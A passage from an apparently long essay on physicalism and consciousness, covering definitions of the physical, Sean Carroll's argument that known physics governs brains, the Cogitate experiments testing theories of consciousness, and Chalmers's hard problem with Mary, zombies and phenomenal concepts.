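Ney imagines physicists in the year 3000 who have had to add irreducible mental entities to their theory. Someone who kept the oath would accept those entities, and Stoljar objects that such a person wouldn't be a physicalist. Ney grants that this could happen, but replies that physicalists and dualists would have different attitudes even if they reached the same conclusion. Stoljar also points out that Democritus, who held that everything is atoms and void, was a physicalist long before modern physics existed.

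The second part of the attitude causes more trouble for consciousness. Someone who came to think that current physics won't explain pain would have to stop accepting that pain exists in order to keep the oath, but a person with toothache would be more reasonable to give it up.

### Jessica Wilson's definition

Jessica Wilson keeps physicalism as a claim but defines the physical in a way that allows for imperfect physics. She restates her 2006 definition in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence* (2024). Something is physical if present physics, or the ideal physics at the end of inquiry, treats it "approximately accurately", and if it isn't fundamentally mental, meaning that it doesn't individually have or bestow mentality.

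The word "accurately" excludes things that physicists have described but that don't exist, such as caloric. It also limits which features count as physical. Physics accurately describes a falling cat's weight and speed but doesn't describe its hunger, so a physicalist has to show that the cat's physical features determine how hungry it is.

The word "approximately" lets things count as physical even if the theory describing them contains errors. Without it, any flaw in the present theory of electrons would stop us from saying today that electrons are physical. An exactly true future physics would include electrons without this qualifier, but physics at the end of inquiry could still be slightly wrong if people ran out of experiments they could do.

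Neither "approximately" nor "accurately" requires physics to be complete. Physicists can treat an electron's behaviour accurately while leaving out its intrinsic nature. Dark matter counts as physical only because Wilson's definition includes future physics. Wilson also sets no margin of error. Fresnel was right about how much light glass reflects but wrong about what light is, so whether he treated light "approximately accurately" depends on which of these we consider. Wilson says the details don't matter much, which is fair for her purpose of showing that some workable definition exists.

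Suppose that future physicists discover a faint feeling in every electron and need it to predict what electrons do. Their theory would treat these feelings accurately, so without the condition about mentality, the feelings would be physical and physicalism could still be true. The condition makes physicalism false in this case, as most people on both sides would say.

| Definition of "physical" | New dark matter particle | Basic feelings in future physics | Basic vital force in future physics |
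|---|---|---|---|
| In current physics | Not physical | Not physical | Not physical |
| In ideal future physics | Physical | Physical | Physical |
| Wilson's | Physical | Not physical | Physical |

The last column is a problem because biologists who believed in a special force in living things saw themselves as opposing physicalism. McLaughlin (2024), in *Wilson on Metaphysical Emergence*, notes that Wilson includes a condition about mind but none about life, though he thinks she would accept one. Adding exclusions one at a time suggests that physicalists are clearer about what they want to rule out than about what "physical" means.

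Suppose instead that each electron has a new property that isn't a feeling, and that billions of these electrons together produce a feeling. The property is physical by Wilson's criterion, because no electron individually has or bestows mentality. Ordinary physicalists already believe much the same about charge, since they think that enough charged particles, suitably arranged, produce pain.

The condition also relies on our knowing what "mental" means. Dove and Elpidorou (2020), in *A Dilemma about the Mental*, argue that this word faces its own version of Hempel's dilemma, because the present understanding of the mind is probably inadequate and nobody knows what a future one will be like. They retell a story in which Herbert Feigl admitted in a lecture that science hadn't yet explained the felt qualities of experience. Rudolf Carnap called out that it was starting to, with the "alpha factor",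 and when Feigl asked what that was, Carnap offered to tell him once Feigl explained what felt qualities were. The story is a good warning against overconfidence, but Wilson's condition needs only some clear cases of the mental, and pain is one.

Brown (2020) offers a counterexample to Wilson's condition. Some philosophers think the whole universe is more fundamental than its parts. If that is true of a universe consisting of a single giant brain or computer, the mental properties of the whole may be fundamental, although the universe seems entirely physical. The example works only for people who already accept that wholes are more fundamental than their parts, but to answer them Wilson would need to explain "fundamentally" differently.

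Even if physics contained no basic feelings, physicalism could be false. McLaughlin considers a basic law of nature, independent of the laws of physics, that connects certain physical states with mental ones. Such a law would make mental properties something extra in the world, even if they had no effects. So physicalists need two claims, one about which things are physical and another about how those things determine everything else.

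### Physics as models and physics as the world

"Physics" can mean a set of models or the world those models describe. In *Physics Is Also Qualia*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people who confuse the two draw bad conclusions about consciousness. For example, some conclude that experience doesn't exist, since physical models seem to cover everything and don't include it. Vinding answers that a society obeys the laws of thermodynamics, and a thermodynamic description of it includes no prices, but inferring that prices don't exist would be absurd.

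Vinding uses the same comparison to make the failure to derive experience from physics seem less mysterious. Nobody can derive economics from quantum theory either, and scientists have many models that don't reduce to one another. On this view, a brain scan and a feeling of grief may be two descriptions of one thing.

The comparison removes one argument against experience, but it doesn't show that experience is physical. Most people accept that if a society's particles, surroundings and history all stayed the same, its prices would too, even if nobody could calculate them from the particles. Physicalists and dualists disagree about whether the same is true of grief. We often can't derive facts like these from physics, but the reasons could differ from case to case.

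Vinding also describes a view of David Pearce's that makes it harder to infer physicalism from the accuracy of physics. Pearce holds that the equations of physics describe the natural world exhaustively, and that the world they describe consists of experience. He calls this "physicalistic idealism". Pearce could accept without reservation that physics accurately represents reality, but his view isn't physicalism on Wilson's definition, because he holds that what exists is fundamentally mental.

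### Levels and standpoints

Some reductionists explain reduction by distinguishing models from the world. On their account, only models have levels. A forecaster's map shows a storm, and a more detailed model would show only molecules of air and water, but the sky doesn't contain a storm in addition to the molecules. They claim that the detailed model would predict at least as well, given enough information and computing power. It would be impractical to use, because a forecaster who tried to follow every molecule would never finish.

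Wilson thinks levels can exist in the world without threatening physicalism. The heat of a pan of water can cook an egg. The exact motion of the molecules can do that too, and it can also push a particular speck of dust to the left. If the heat has some but not all of the molecular motion's powers, Wilson counts it as a distinct feature and calls it "weakly emergent". Physicalism would be threatened only if the heat could do something that the molecular motion couldn't. So physicalists can disagree about whether storms and pains are additional things, as long as storms and pains add no new powers.

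A complete physical model would give the position of every object but have no marker reading "you are here". If the universe is large enough to contain an exact copy of the Earth, no description of your surroundings could settle which of the two planets you are on, though you can pick out your own by pointing at the ground. The usual answer is that this puzzle concerns how people refer to things, not what exists. Lost visitors who find the marker on a fairground map learn where they are, but the fairground contains nothing more than the map already showed. That answer is convincing, and it means that someone could know every physical fact and still have something to learn, even if the physical model left out nothing that exists.

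Words that don't yet have a physical definition, such as "imagination", also raise a difficulty. "Water" was once such a word, since people used it long before chemists identified water as H₂O. A physicalist can reply that the stuff in rivers was H₂O all along and people just didn't know it. This is a good reason not to reject physicalism merely because a definition is missing, but it doesn't show that a physical definition of imagination will be found.

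A more serious puzzle is about evidence. People believe physics because of observations, so a physicalist needs to explain what an observation is, but "observer" isn't a term in the equations. One answer is that an observer is a physical system that records information and uses it. By this definition, a bird that shelters when clouds gather is an observer. A rock warmed by the sun is not, because it carries a record of the weather but doesn't use it. This definition accounts for behaviour, but it is incomplete if observing also requires experience.

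Defenders of physicalism sometimes appeal to a simulated world, a grid of squares that switch on and off by simple rules. Creatures evolve there, talk to one another and insist that the rules can't explain their minds. Someone watching from outside could explain everything they did, including their insistence, using only the rules, so perhaps we are also wrong to insist that physics can't explain our minds. Critics reply that the watcher sees only squares, and needs ideas from ordinary life, like "talking" and "mind", to find any creatures. That is true, but the squares would still determine what the creatures did. It is not obvious, though, that the watcher could learn from the squares whether the creatures felt anything.

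### Physicalism in each phrase

If physicalism is stated in terms of accurate representation, it can say that everything is, or is fixed by, things that physics accurately represents, none of which is fundamentally mental. If "physics" means current physics, the claim has definite content, and a stated margin of error protects it from small errors, but a single basic particle missing from current physics would make it false. If "physics" includes future physics, new particles wouldn't make the claim false, but it loses much of its content. The remaining claim is that the basic things aren't mental. This part matters most for consciousness, but the accuracy of physics doesn't support it by itself, as Pearce's view shows.

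Using "best approximated", physicalists can claim that, of all the accounts anyone has given of what the world consists of, the one that includes only physical things comes closest to the truth. They can define physical things by current physics and keep this claim after physicists find a new particle, because it doesn't imply that the account is complete. But every account so far, including the closest, could be badly wrong. The claim also leaves open how to measure closeness. Physicalism in this form could be true even if pain weren't physical, because an account with no place for irreducible feelings might still come closest overall if it is right about stars, rocks and oceans and wrong only about some animals on one planet.

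## Whether the limits of physics leave room for consciousness

Physics is only an approximation, but that alone is a weak reason to think that consciousness may lie in what it gets wrong. People who doubt that pain is physical sometimes make this inference. The school formula for a pendulum gives too short a period, but that error doesn't suggest that something nonphysical is slowing the bob. In Discover's *the effective field theory of everyday life revisited*, the physicist Sean Carroll similarly argues that not fully understanding superconductivity, cancer or consciousness doesn't mean that everything scientists think they know might be wrong.

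A better version of the inference gives a reason to expect the error in brains. Someone who touches a hot stove pulls away, apparently because of how the burn feels. If no known physical process can explain the feeling, and the feeling moves muscles, then something missing from physics affects the matter in brains. Physicists have tested their equations most precisely on a few particles at a time, so they might have missed this effect.

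Evidence from another science has exposed a gap in physics before. In the nineteenth century William Thomson calculated that the Sun had probably been shining for less than 100 million years, because no known source of energy could have kept it going longer. Many geologists correctly thought the Earth was older than that. The Sun runs on nuclear fusion, which nobody had discovered yet.

### Carroll's argument

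Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that physicists already know the laws governing the particles in everyday objects, including brains. These laws make up the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity. Carroll doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, or that knowing about particles helps much with psychology.

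The physicist Steven Weinberg argued that any deeper theory will look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it obeys quantum mechanics and relativity, keeps widely separated events independent of each other, and contains particles. If our world meets these conditions, whatever underlies the known fields can affect a brain only through quantum fields.

The Core Theory is an effective theory, so its errors should grow with the energy at which particles interact. Accelerators have tested it up to about 10¹¹ electron volts. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electron volts, and the chemical reactions in living things involve less than 100. Physicists would have to be wrong about the theory's range by a factor of a billion for it to fail at the energies found in brains. If the leading unknown correction shrinks with the square of the energy, its effect at 100 electron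 volts would be about one part in 10¹⁸. Thomson's mistake was different, because fusion releases millions of electron volts and physicists of his time had studied nothing like it.

The other possibility is an undiscovered field. About 10²¹ neutrinos pass through a person in a lifetime, and only about one interacts with an atom in the body. The field's particles would have to interact far more than that to influence thought, but then accelerators should have produced them. In quantum field theory, any particle that can scatter off an electron can also appear, along with its antiparticle, when an electron and a positron annihilate. Physicists have checked for such particles by measuring how quickly the Z, a heavy relative of the photon, decays. The result implies 2.984 kinds of neutrino, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and three are known. This rules out another particle that interacts at least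 as strongly as a neutrino, unless its mass is more than half the Z's.

Heavier particles could exist, but they would have to be rare, or they would outweigh all the dark matter. If each had a mass of 10¹¹ electron volts, there could be at most about three per litre, or four in a brain, which contains roughly 10²⁷ ordinary particles.

Experiments also limit how strong any undiscovered force could be. A force with a range of a millimetre or more would have to be less than a thousandth as strong as gravity, which is itself negligible between two parts of a brain. A force with a range of a thousandth of a millimetre could be a billion times stronger than gravity, but would still be about 10²⁷ times weaker than electromagnetism.

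If Carroll is right, physical events in the brain have only physical causes. Philosophers call this the causal completeness, or causal closure, of the physical. A nonphysical mind could then move a hand only if the equations did not correctly describe the matter in brains.

### How a mind could change the equations

Carroll, in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*, considers what such a change might look like. An electron's charge q might depend on the mental situation S around it, so that

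q → q(S).

If the masses or charges of particles in a person's neurons changed when the person was in pain, chemical reactions there would run at a different rate. Energy would not be conserved unless some mental store of energy made up the difference.

Electrons might instead have mental states of their own. If each could be happy or sad, independently of its other properties, physicists' predictions of how often particles scatter would be badly wrong, because those calculations have to count every possible state. Chemistry would also be different, since an atom's innermost shell holds two electrons because an electron has two spin states, and with the extra states it would hold four. If all electrons were always happy, none of this would follow, but their happiness would make no difference to what they did.

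Carroll accepts that some change to the equations is possible, but asks anyone who proposes one to specify it. This demand is partly too strict, because people can have good evidence that a theory is wrong before they know how to correct it. Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit 56 years before Einstein explained it. But he had measurements that disagreed with Newton's law, and nobody has found a comparable discrepancy in a neuron.

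### Where the argument could fail

Most of the premises are empirical, so a new measurement could overturn the limits on particles and forces. But the old measurements would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the error to matter for the brain. Weinberg's claim about low energies is less secure, since he called it a "folk theorem" and nobody has proved it rigorously. The claim would not apply if relativity or quantum mechanics failed in brains, although both have passed very precise tests elsewhere.

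Carroll says that the argument assumes the world is entirely physical, and that otherwise "all bets are off". This premise isn't empirical, and because the argument depends on it, it can't independently prove physicalism. It does show which well-tested results dualists have to contradict if they think the mind moves matter.

Some critics doubt that laws found in simple systems also hold in complex ones. Carroll concedes that existing data don't necessarily rule out laws that apply only to complex arrangements of particles. For example, particles arranged as a brain might produce a force that the same particles arranged as a cantaloupe would not. As far as he knows, nobody has investigated this carefully.

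He doubts it mainly because the Core Theory is local. A field at one point responds only to the fields at that point, so an electron behaves the same way in a brain as in a rock. A brain is also nearly empty by the standards of particle physics. If it were divided into cubes as wide as the electron's Compton wavelength (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ centimetres), fewer than one cube in 100,000 would contain a particle.

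This makes a special law for brains unlikely, but the direct evidence from nerves is much less precise than the evidence from accelerators. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used their measurements of ion flow through the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre to calculate how fast a signal should travel. They got 18.8 metres a second, 11% below the measured speed of 21.2. This was a great success, but physicists have tested the electron's magnetism to about a part in a trillion. Confidence that the Core Theory holds in brains comes mostly from extrapolation.

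Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions the principle that small-scale facts always determine large-scale ones. Adlam argues that the mathematics connecting the two scales can usually run in either direction, so it is at least technically possible that the principle is false. That is a reason not to treat the principle as proven, but not evidence that neurons disobey the Core Theory.

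The measurement problem is another possible gap. Quantum theory gives only the probabilities of different results, so perhaps the mind influences which result occurs. Carroll writes the usual rule for a result's probability as p = |ψ|², where ψ is the number the quantum state assigns to that result, and imagines a new rule in which p also depends on something mental.

A rule that let conscious desires change a neuron's probability of firing would conflict with quantum theory. Suppose quantum theory gives a neuron a 50% chance of firing, and wanting coffee raises the chance to 60%. In 1,000 trials, the neuron would fire about 600 times instead of 500, a difference of more than six standard deviations. If wanting coffee left the chance at 50%, it wouldn't change how often the neuron fired. In practice, nobody can calculate such a probability for a real neuron, so a small influence could go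 unnoticed. But it would still require a new law of physics, because the present laws don't allow it.

Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff have proposed that quantum states collapse in the brain under certain physical conditions, and that this explains some of our mental abilities. As Carroll points out, their proposal does no more than any other physical account to explain why there is experience at all.

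The most important objection is that the argument concerns only behaviour. The Core Theory might predict that a person will say "ouch" without describing how the burn feels. Carroll replies that mental features must either change the equations or have no influence on behaviour, and that a feeling with no influence on behaviour isn't what anyone means by consciousness.

A third possibility is that feelings are among the causes physicists have already counted. Physicalists can say that a feeling is part of the brain activity that physics already describes, and Russellian monists can say that it is the intrinsic nature of that activity. Carroll considers a chain in which a physical state always leads to a certain mental state, which leads to some behaviour. He treats the mental state as having no effect because the physical state alone is enough to predict the behaviour. But an event can be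 a cause even if we don't need to mention it to make the prediction. If three dominoes stand in a row, anyone can predict the fall of the last from the push on the first, but the middle one still knocks over the last. Carroll's argument gives strong reasons to doubt that feelings affect matter in some way that physics leaves out, but it doesn't rule out this third possibility.

### Prediction, production and identity

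If known physics governs the matter in brains, scientists who want to explain consciousness physically have to look at how that matter is organised. Their claims can differ greatly in strength. They might predict when a person will have an experience, claim that a certain mechanism produces it, or claim that the experience is identical to the mechanism. Similarly, a falling barometer helps to predict lightning, colliding ice particles produce it by separating electric charges in a cloud, and lightning itself is an electrical discharge.

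Global neuronal workspace theory, whose best-known defender is Stanislas Dehaene, holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcast, which begins with a sudden burst of activity called ignition. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, measured by a quantity called phi. Its supporters expect to find the highest phi towards the back of the cortex. According to Nautilus, Dehaene's theory "associates" consciousness with its mechanism, while Tononi's "identifies" the two.

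### The Cogitate experiment

In a project called Cogitate, supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against them. Researchers who favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report the outcome in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

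The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and the faces, for example, could look left, right or straight ahead. Participants pressed a button when they saw specific targets, such as one face and one object. In other parts of the experiment, they looked for letters and shapes instead, so the researchers could study what happened when a face was irrelevant to the task.

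Brain scanners measured blood flow in 120 of the participants and magnetic fields in 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The researchers used a third of the usable scanner data to refine their methods and tested the predictions on the rest.

| Prediction | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Passed at the back of the brain | Mixed at the front: category, but little or no sign of orientation |
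| How activity changes while a picture is visible | Passed, except that information about orientation faded | Failed: no ignition when the picture disappeared |
| Which areas synchronise | Failed: no lasting synchrony at the back | Failed on the agreed measure, but passed on one added later |

A computer using data from electrodes at the back of the brain could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy for about as long as the picture was visible. With data from the front, it could do so with about 70% accuracy, and only for a few tenths of a second. The data from the front gave no information about which way a face was looking, although the participants could see this clearly. Adding it to the data from the back didn't improve the results.

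The workspace theory did worst on timing. It implies that the prefrontal cortex should respond when a picture appears and again when it disappears, because the person's experience changes both times. Of 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, 123 recorded a response when a picture appeared, but none recorded the predicted pair of responses. Insensitive equipment is an unlikely explanation, since the same analysis found such pairs in visual areas.

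Integrated information theory passed the agreed test of timing, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain stayed active for as long as the picture lasted. It failed most clearly on synchrony. The theory implies that areas at the back of the brain should stay synchronised throughout an experience, but the synchrony was brief and at lower frequencies than predicted. The theory's supporters blame the placement of the electrodes. Their explanation has some merit, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

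The experiment tested the theories' predictions about where and when brain activity occurs, but not their central ideas. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that a theorist could respond to a failed prediction by proposing that the workspace or the region of highest phi is in another part of the brain.

*GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, a paper by supporters of the workspace theory, makes the more serious objection that every picture was clearly visible, so the experiment could not compare conscious with unconscious processing. This weakens the evidence from passed tests more than the evidence from failed ones. The sensor in a security camera also carries information about a face for exactly as long as the face is in view, so passing that kind of test isn't much evidence of consciousness. But if a mechanism is necessary for experience,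 it should be present whenever people plainly see something, so its absence counts against the theory that proposes it.

### Newer tests

The second Cogitate experiment deals with this complaint. Cogitate Consortium's *Overview of COGITATE* explains that participants play an absorbing video game while faces and objects appear in the background, and that they sometimes don't notice these images. Researchers can then compare brain activity when people see an image with activity when they miss one of the same kind.

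*Two stages of processing for visual awareness* reports an experiment that separated seeing a picture during a game from reporting it. In a third of the trials, the game stopped half a second after the picture appeared, and players said whether they had seen anything. The researchers used these trials to train a computer to distinguish seen from unseen pictures by the players' brain activity. The computer then classified the remaining trials, in which players weren't asked what they saw. The study identified two stages of processing linked to awareness. This is better evidence about when experience occurs, though the computer's training still relied on players' reports.

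*Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on monkeys and mice that interfere with brain activity as well as record it. In these experiments, the workspace theory makes no strong prediction about what happens when a stimulus ends. Revising a failed prediction is reasonable, but fewer results can then count against the revised theory.

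Another project, Intrepid, tests integrated information theory against two theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) compare all three in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*. One experiment uses the blind spot, where the optic nerve leaves the eye and no cells detect light. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* explains that, according to integrated information theory, differences in how neurons are connected should distort the space a person sees even where the neurons are inactive. This prediction is risky because most theories link experience to what neurons do, not just to how they are connected.

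Another Intrepid experiment tests the theory of active inference with a moving pattern that makes a stationary spot seem to vanish. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* predicts that people who move their eyes to sample the scene will notice changes sooner than people who keep their eyes still, even when the same light reaches their retinas.

Some researchers doubt that tests like these will settle much. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* attributes the problem more to the measurements than to the theories, because several theories predict similar activity in the prefrontal cortex and a result there can't distinguish between them. Highfield (2026), in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, reports that the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen think the grand theories haven't proved useful. The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness*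 (2026) traces the impasse to the assumption that waking life consists of a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, experimenters may be looking for the neural basis of something that doesn't exist.

### What the data support

The data give some support to claims about prediction, but they support claims about brain regions more than they support either theory as a whole. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of studies using electrodes inside the brain, finds the results broadly consistent with the view that conscious perception occurs in sensory areas beyond the first ones that signals reach. This finding fits integrated information theory, but it also fits several theories that do not use phi.

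Recordings of brain activity alone can't show that a mechanism produces experience, because the activity might result from the experience or from something else that causes both, so researchers have to intervene. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*, reports that stimulating the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain. Two neuroscientists infer that raw consciousness arises in the brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord.

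The stimulation results are good evidence that activity in the cortex can cause some experiences. They don't show that the cortex produces those experiences by itself, because the stimulation might work by activating other parts of the brain. The lack of pain is weak evidence for the brainstem, because pain might depend on a pattern of activity across the cortex that an electrode in one place can't create. To show that global broadcasting or high phi produces experience, researchers would have to change that feature while keeping the rest of the brain's activity as similar as possible, which the Cogitate experiment did not attempt.

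Evidence for identity is even harder to get. Suppose phi turned out to match people's experiences perfectly, even when researchers changed it directly. Tononi could say that the experience is the network's capacity to influence itself, while a dualist could say that a basic law of nature connects the experience to that capacity. The two views would predict the same results in every experiment, much as Bohm's theory and many worlds do for the spin of an electron.

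Experiments can still refute an identity. If someone clearly had the experience without the mechanism, or the mechanism without the experience, the two could not be the same thing. If they always occur together, the usual reason to prefer identity is simplicity, since it requires one thing rather than two things and a law linking them. Chemists had a further reason to identify water with H₂O, because the molecule's structure explains why ice floats and salt dissolves. Integrated information theory is meant to offer a similar explanation, in which the way neurons are connected accounts for why space looks extended. Even if the blind-spot experiment succeeds, it will support that explanation for only one feature of vision, and a dualist could still treat the link between neural connections and experience as another basic law.

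## Whether a complete physical description would leave experience out

*Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers, 2002) argues that nobody could deduce how a burned hand feels from a physical description of the person, even if the physics were complete and free of errors and the description covered every cell in the brain. Chalmers doesn't doubt that scientists can explain how a brain detects damage, remembers it and produces the word "ouch". He calls these the "easy problems". The "hard problem" is to explain why any experience accompanies these processes.

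### The structure-and-dynamics argument

Chalmers's argument has three premises:

- Physical descriptions give only structure and dynamics, meaning how things are arranged and related, and how this changes over time.
- From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
- Truths about experience are not truths about structure and dynamics.

It follows that nobody can deduce truths about experience from a physical description, however well they reason. To conclude that physicalism is false, Chalmers must also assume that a good enough reasoner could deduce everything the physical facts determine.

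The first premise goes back to Russell. Chalmers expects it to stay true however physics develops, because relativity and quantum mechanics introduced only new structures.

The argument doesn't depend on any error in physics. Einstein's correction to Mercury's predicted orbit gave astronomers a better account of how Mercury moves, and a correction to the physics of nerve cells would give a better account of how they fire. If the premises are true, nobody could work out how a burn feels from either an approximate physics or an exact one.

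People can deduce surprising things from structure and dynamics. A powerful enough computer could start with molecules of air and water and deduce a hurricane. But a hurricane is an arrangement of moving air and water, so what the computer deduces is still structure and dynamics.

Stoljar points out in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?* that such deductions don't always stay within structure if structure means only relations, because one can deduce a shape from distances. If each of four points is 1 metre from two of the others and √2 metres from the third, they form a square. Being square is a property of the whole figure, not a relation between it and something else.

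The philosopher Derk Pereboom draws a different distinction. A property is "comparatively intrinsic" if a thing has it in itself, but only because of how the thing's parts are related, as with the square. All other intrinsic properties are "absolutely intrinsic". Chalmers's argument would then work if physics can't describe absolutely intrinsic properties and the feel of velvet, for example, is one of them. Stoljar replies that nobody knows whether it is, because people who stroke velvet can tell by introspection how it feels, but not whether the feeling results from relations among simpler parts.

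Chalmers later defined a structural description as one that uses only words for space and time, laws of nature, mathematics and logic. Stoljar objects that Chalmers also defines spatial words by the experiences that spatial things normally cause. So "something causes spatial experiences" counts as a structural truth, and one can deduce from it that experiences exist. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, answers that a small change to the argument avoids this problem. One could, for instance, restrict the premise about experience to truths about what particular experiences are like.

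Stoljar's point about velvet is harder to answer. Chalmers can say that anyone who understands the distances between the four points can see why they form a square, while nobody can see why an arrangement of nerve cells should feel like velvet. That is true today, but physicalists disagree with Chalmers about why.

### Mary and the zombies

In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined a perfect mathematician who knew everything about the structure of ammonia molecules, and argued that even this mathematician couldn't predict how ammonia smells. Frank Jackson's better-known version is about Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she comes out and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If so, she couldn't have deduced it from the physical facts. Knut Nordby, a Norwegian biologist who studied colour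 vision, was in a similar position in real life because his eyes had no working colour receptors.

David Lewis held that Mary gains only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. Someone who has read everything about cycling still can't ride without practice, but this doesn't mean the books left out a fact about bicycles. However, Mary can also wonder whether other people's experience of red is like hers. Her guess will be true or false, which an ability can't be, so she seems to have gained something more.

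A philosophical zombie is an exact physical copy of a conscious person but has no experience. It winces and complains about its burns just as the person does. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist. But if they are conceivable, meaning that careful thought finds no contradiction in the idea, and if whatever is conceivable in this sense is possible, then the physical facts don't determine experience. Symmetry in a picture made of dots is different, because nobody can coherently imagine the same arrangement of dots without the same symmetry.

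Carroll gives a parallel argument for the opposite conclusion. He thinks it is also conceivable that consciousness is purely physical. If that is possible, zombies are impossible, since an exact physical copy of a conscious person would be conscious too. Carroll concludes that people find zombies conceivable only if they already find a physical account of consciousness inconceivable. If he is right, the zombie case is a clear way to state the disagreement but won't persuade many people.

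### Physicalists who think the deduction works

Brian Tomasik holds that someone who knew the laws of physics could deduce that consciousness exists. On Reducing Suffering, he compares consciousness to a car. To a small child, a car is something that makes a noise and takes people places. Someone who knew how atoms behave could simulate them in various arrangements and discover that some arrangements do both. There would be no further question whether those arrangements were really cars. Tomasik thinks "consciousness" is also a name for certain processes, so anyone who found those processes in the simulation would have found consciousness. In his view, a zombie would be as absurd as a creature that had all the biological properties of life but wasn't alive.

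Chalmers replies that life was a different kind of problem from consciousness. Biologists who believed in a life force doubted that physics could explain growth and reproduction, but few of them thought that life involved anything else that needed explaining. A burn does seem to involve something else, namely how it feels.

Tomasik accepts that people have experiences, but thinks their intuitions about what experience is could be mistaken. He mentions the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal. The comparison shows that the intuition could be wrong, but gives little reason to think it is, because anyone can check the lines with a ruler and there is no independent measurement showing that a feeling is only a process.

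Other physicalists argue that physics can explain how a brain represents damage, and that feeling pain is just representing damage in the right way. Chalmers answers that "represent" has two meanings here. In one sense, a smoke alarm represents smoke because it responds to smoke suitably. Physics can explain this, but nobody infers that the alarm feels anything. In the other sense, representing smoke means having an experience of smoke, which is what the physicalists set out to explain.

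If Tomasik is right, a physical description of the brain can include everything about experience even if it is slightly wrong about every electron, as long as it gets the relevant processes right.

Stoljar hopes that experience could be deduced from a better physics. On the view he calls Nagelian monism, after Thomas Nagel, present physics leaves out some physical properties that help determine experience. Zombies seem possible, on this view, only because we don't know about these properties. Physicists once tried to explain electricity mechanically, and eventually had to accept electric fields as basic. Nagel thought that the mental differs from the physical far more than the electrical differs from the mechanical.

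Chalmers expects any new property to be structural, as electric fields were. Nagelian monism also requires present physics to be incomplete in a way that matters for brains, which fits poorly with the evidence that no undiscovered particle or force affects them. Stoljar can reply that the missing properties may underlie the known particles without changing their behaviour, but nobody can yet say what those properties are.

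### One state and two concepts

Other physicalists accept that nobody can deduce how a burn feels from a physical description, but deny that the feeling is anything beyond the physical. Yetter-Chappell, in *Dissolving Type-B Physicalism*, cites a 2009 survey in which 138 philosophers of mind thought zombies either inconceivable or conceivable but impossible. About two-thirds of them chose the second answer.

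On this view, pain is identical to some physical state. Philosophers traditionally use the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, as a stand-in for whatever that state turns out to be. Scientists have to discover the identity by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Papineau (2010), in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, argues that an identity needs no further explanation. One can ask why Samuel Clemens had a second name, Mark Twain, but not why Clemens was Twain. Papineau adds that some truths, such as that today is Tuesday, aren't mysterious even though nobody can deduce them from physics.

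Pain still seems very different from nerve fibres firing, which Papineau and Brian Loar attribute to phenomenal concepts, the special concepts people use for their own experiences. People think of C-fibres by description, but they can think of pain directly, by how it feels. Loar compared this to recognition, as when someone has a familiar feeling and thinks "that kind again" without being able to describe it.

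Papineau once compared phenomenal concepts to quotation. A sentence about the word "dog" contains that word, and in the same way a thought about pain might contain a pain, or an imagined one. A thought about C-fibres contains no pain, so people conclude that the firing of C-fibres leaves the hurt out. But the hurt is missing only from the thought, which doesn't show that it is missing from the fibres.

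Papineau's *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* revises this account because it would rule out an ordinary thought. Some time after seeing a rose, Mary can think, correctly, that she is not now having or imagining that experience. She couldn't if the thought had to contain the experience. The revised account compares phenomenal concepts to the stored patterns that let someone recognise a bird they have seen before.

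*Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* explains why this strategy is attractive. The strategy's defenders may not be able to explain experience physically, but they hope to do "the next best thing" and explain physically why people find an explanatory gap.

Chalmers objects with a dilemma about whether a zombie would have these special concepts. If a zombie would lack them, the concepts themselves involve something that nobody can deduce from physics. If a zombie would have them, they can't explain what people know about their experience, because the zombie would have the concepts without that knowledge. Katalin Balog replies that physicalists may describe the concepts as containing real experiences, because they think experiences are physical. Her reply is consistent, but it will persuade only people who already accept that experiences are physical.

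Chalmers also thinks the comparison with water fails. Someone with a full physical description of the world could deduce that water is H₂O by finding out which molecules fill the rivers and freeze into floating ice, but they couldn't deduce pain from C-fibres in this way. Elsewhere in science, a connection that nobody can derive from anything deeper counts as a basic law, and Chalmers considers calling the connection between C-fibres and pain an identity "more akin to theft than to honest toil". Polcyn, in *Brian Loar on Physicalism and Phenomenal Concepts*, similarly objects that Loar doesn't explain why the two kinds of concept should apply to the same things.

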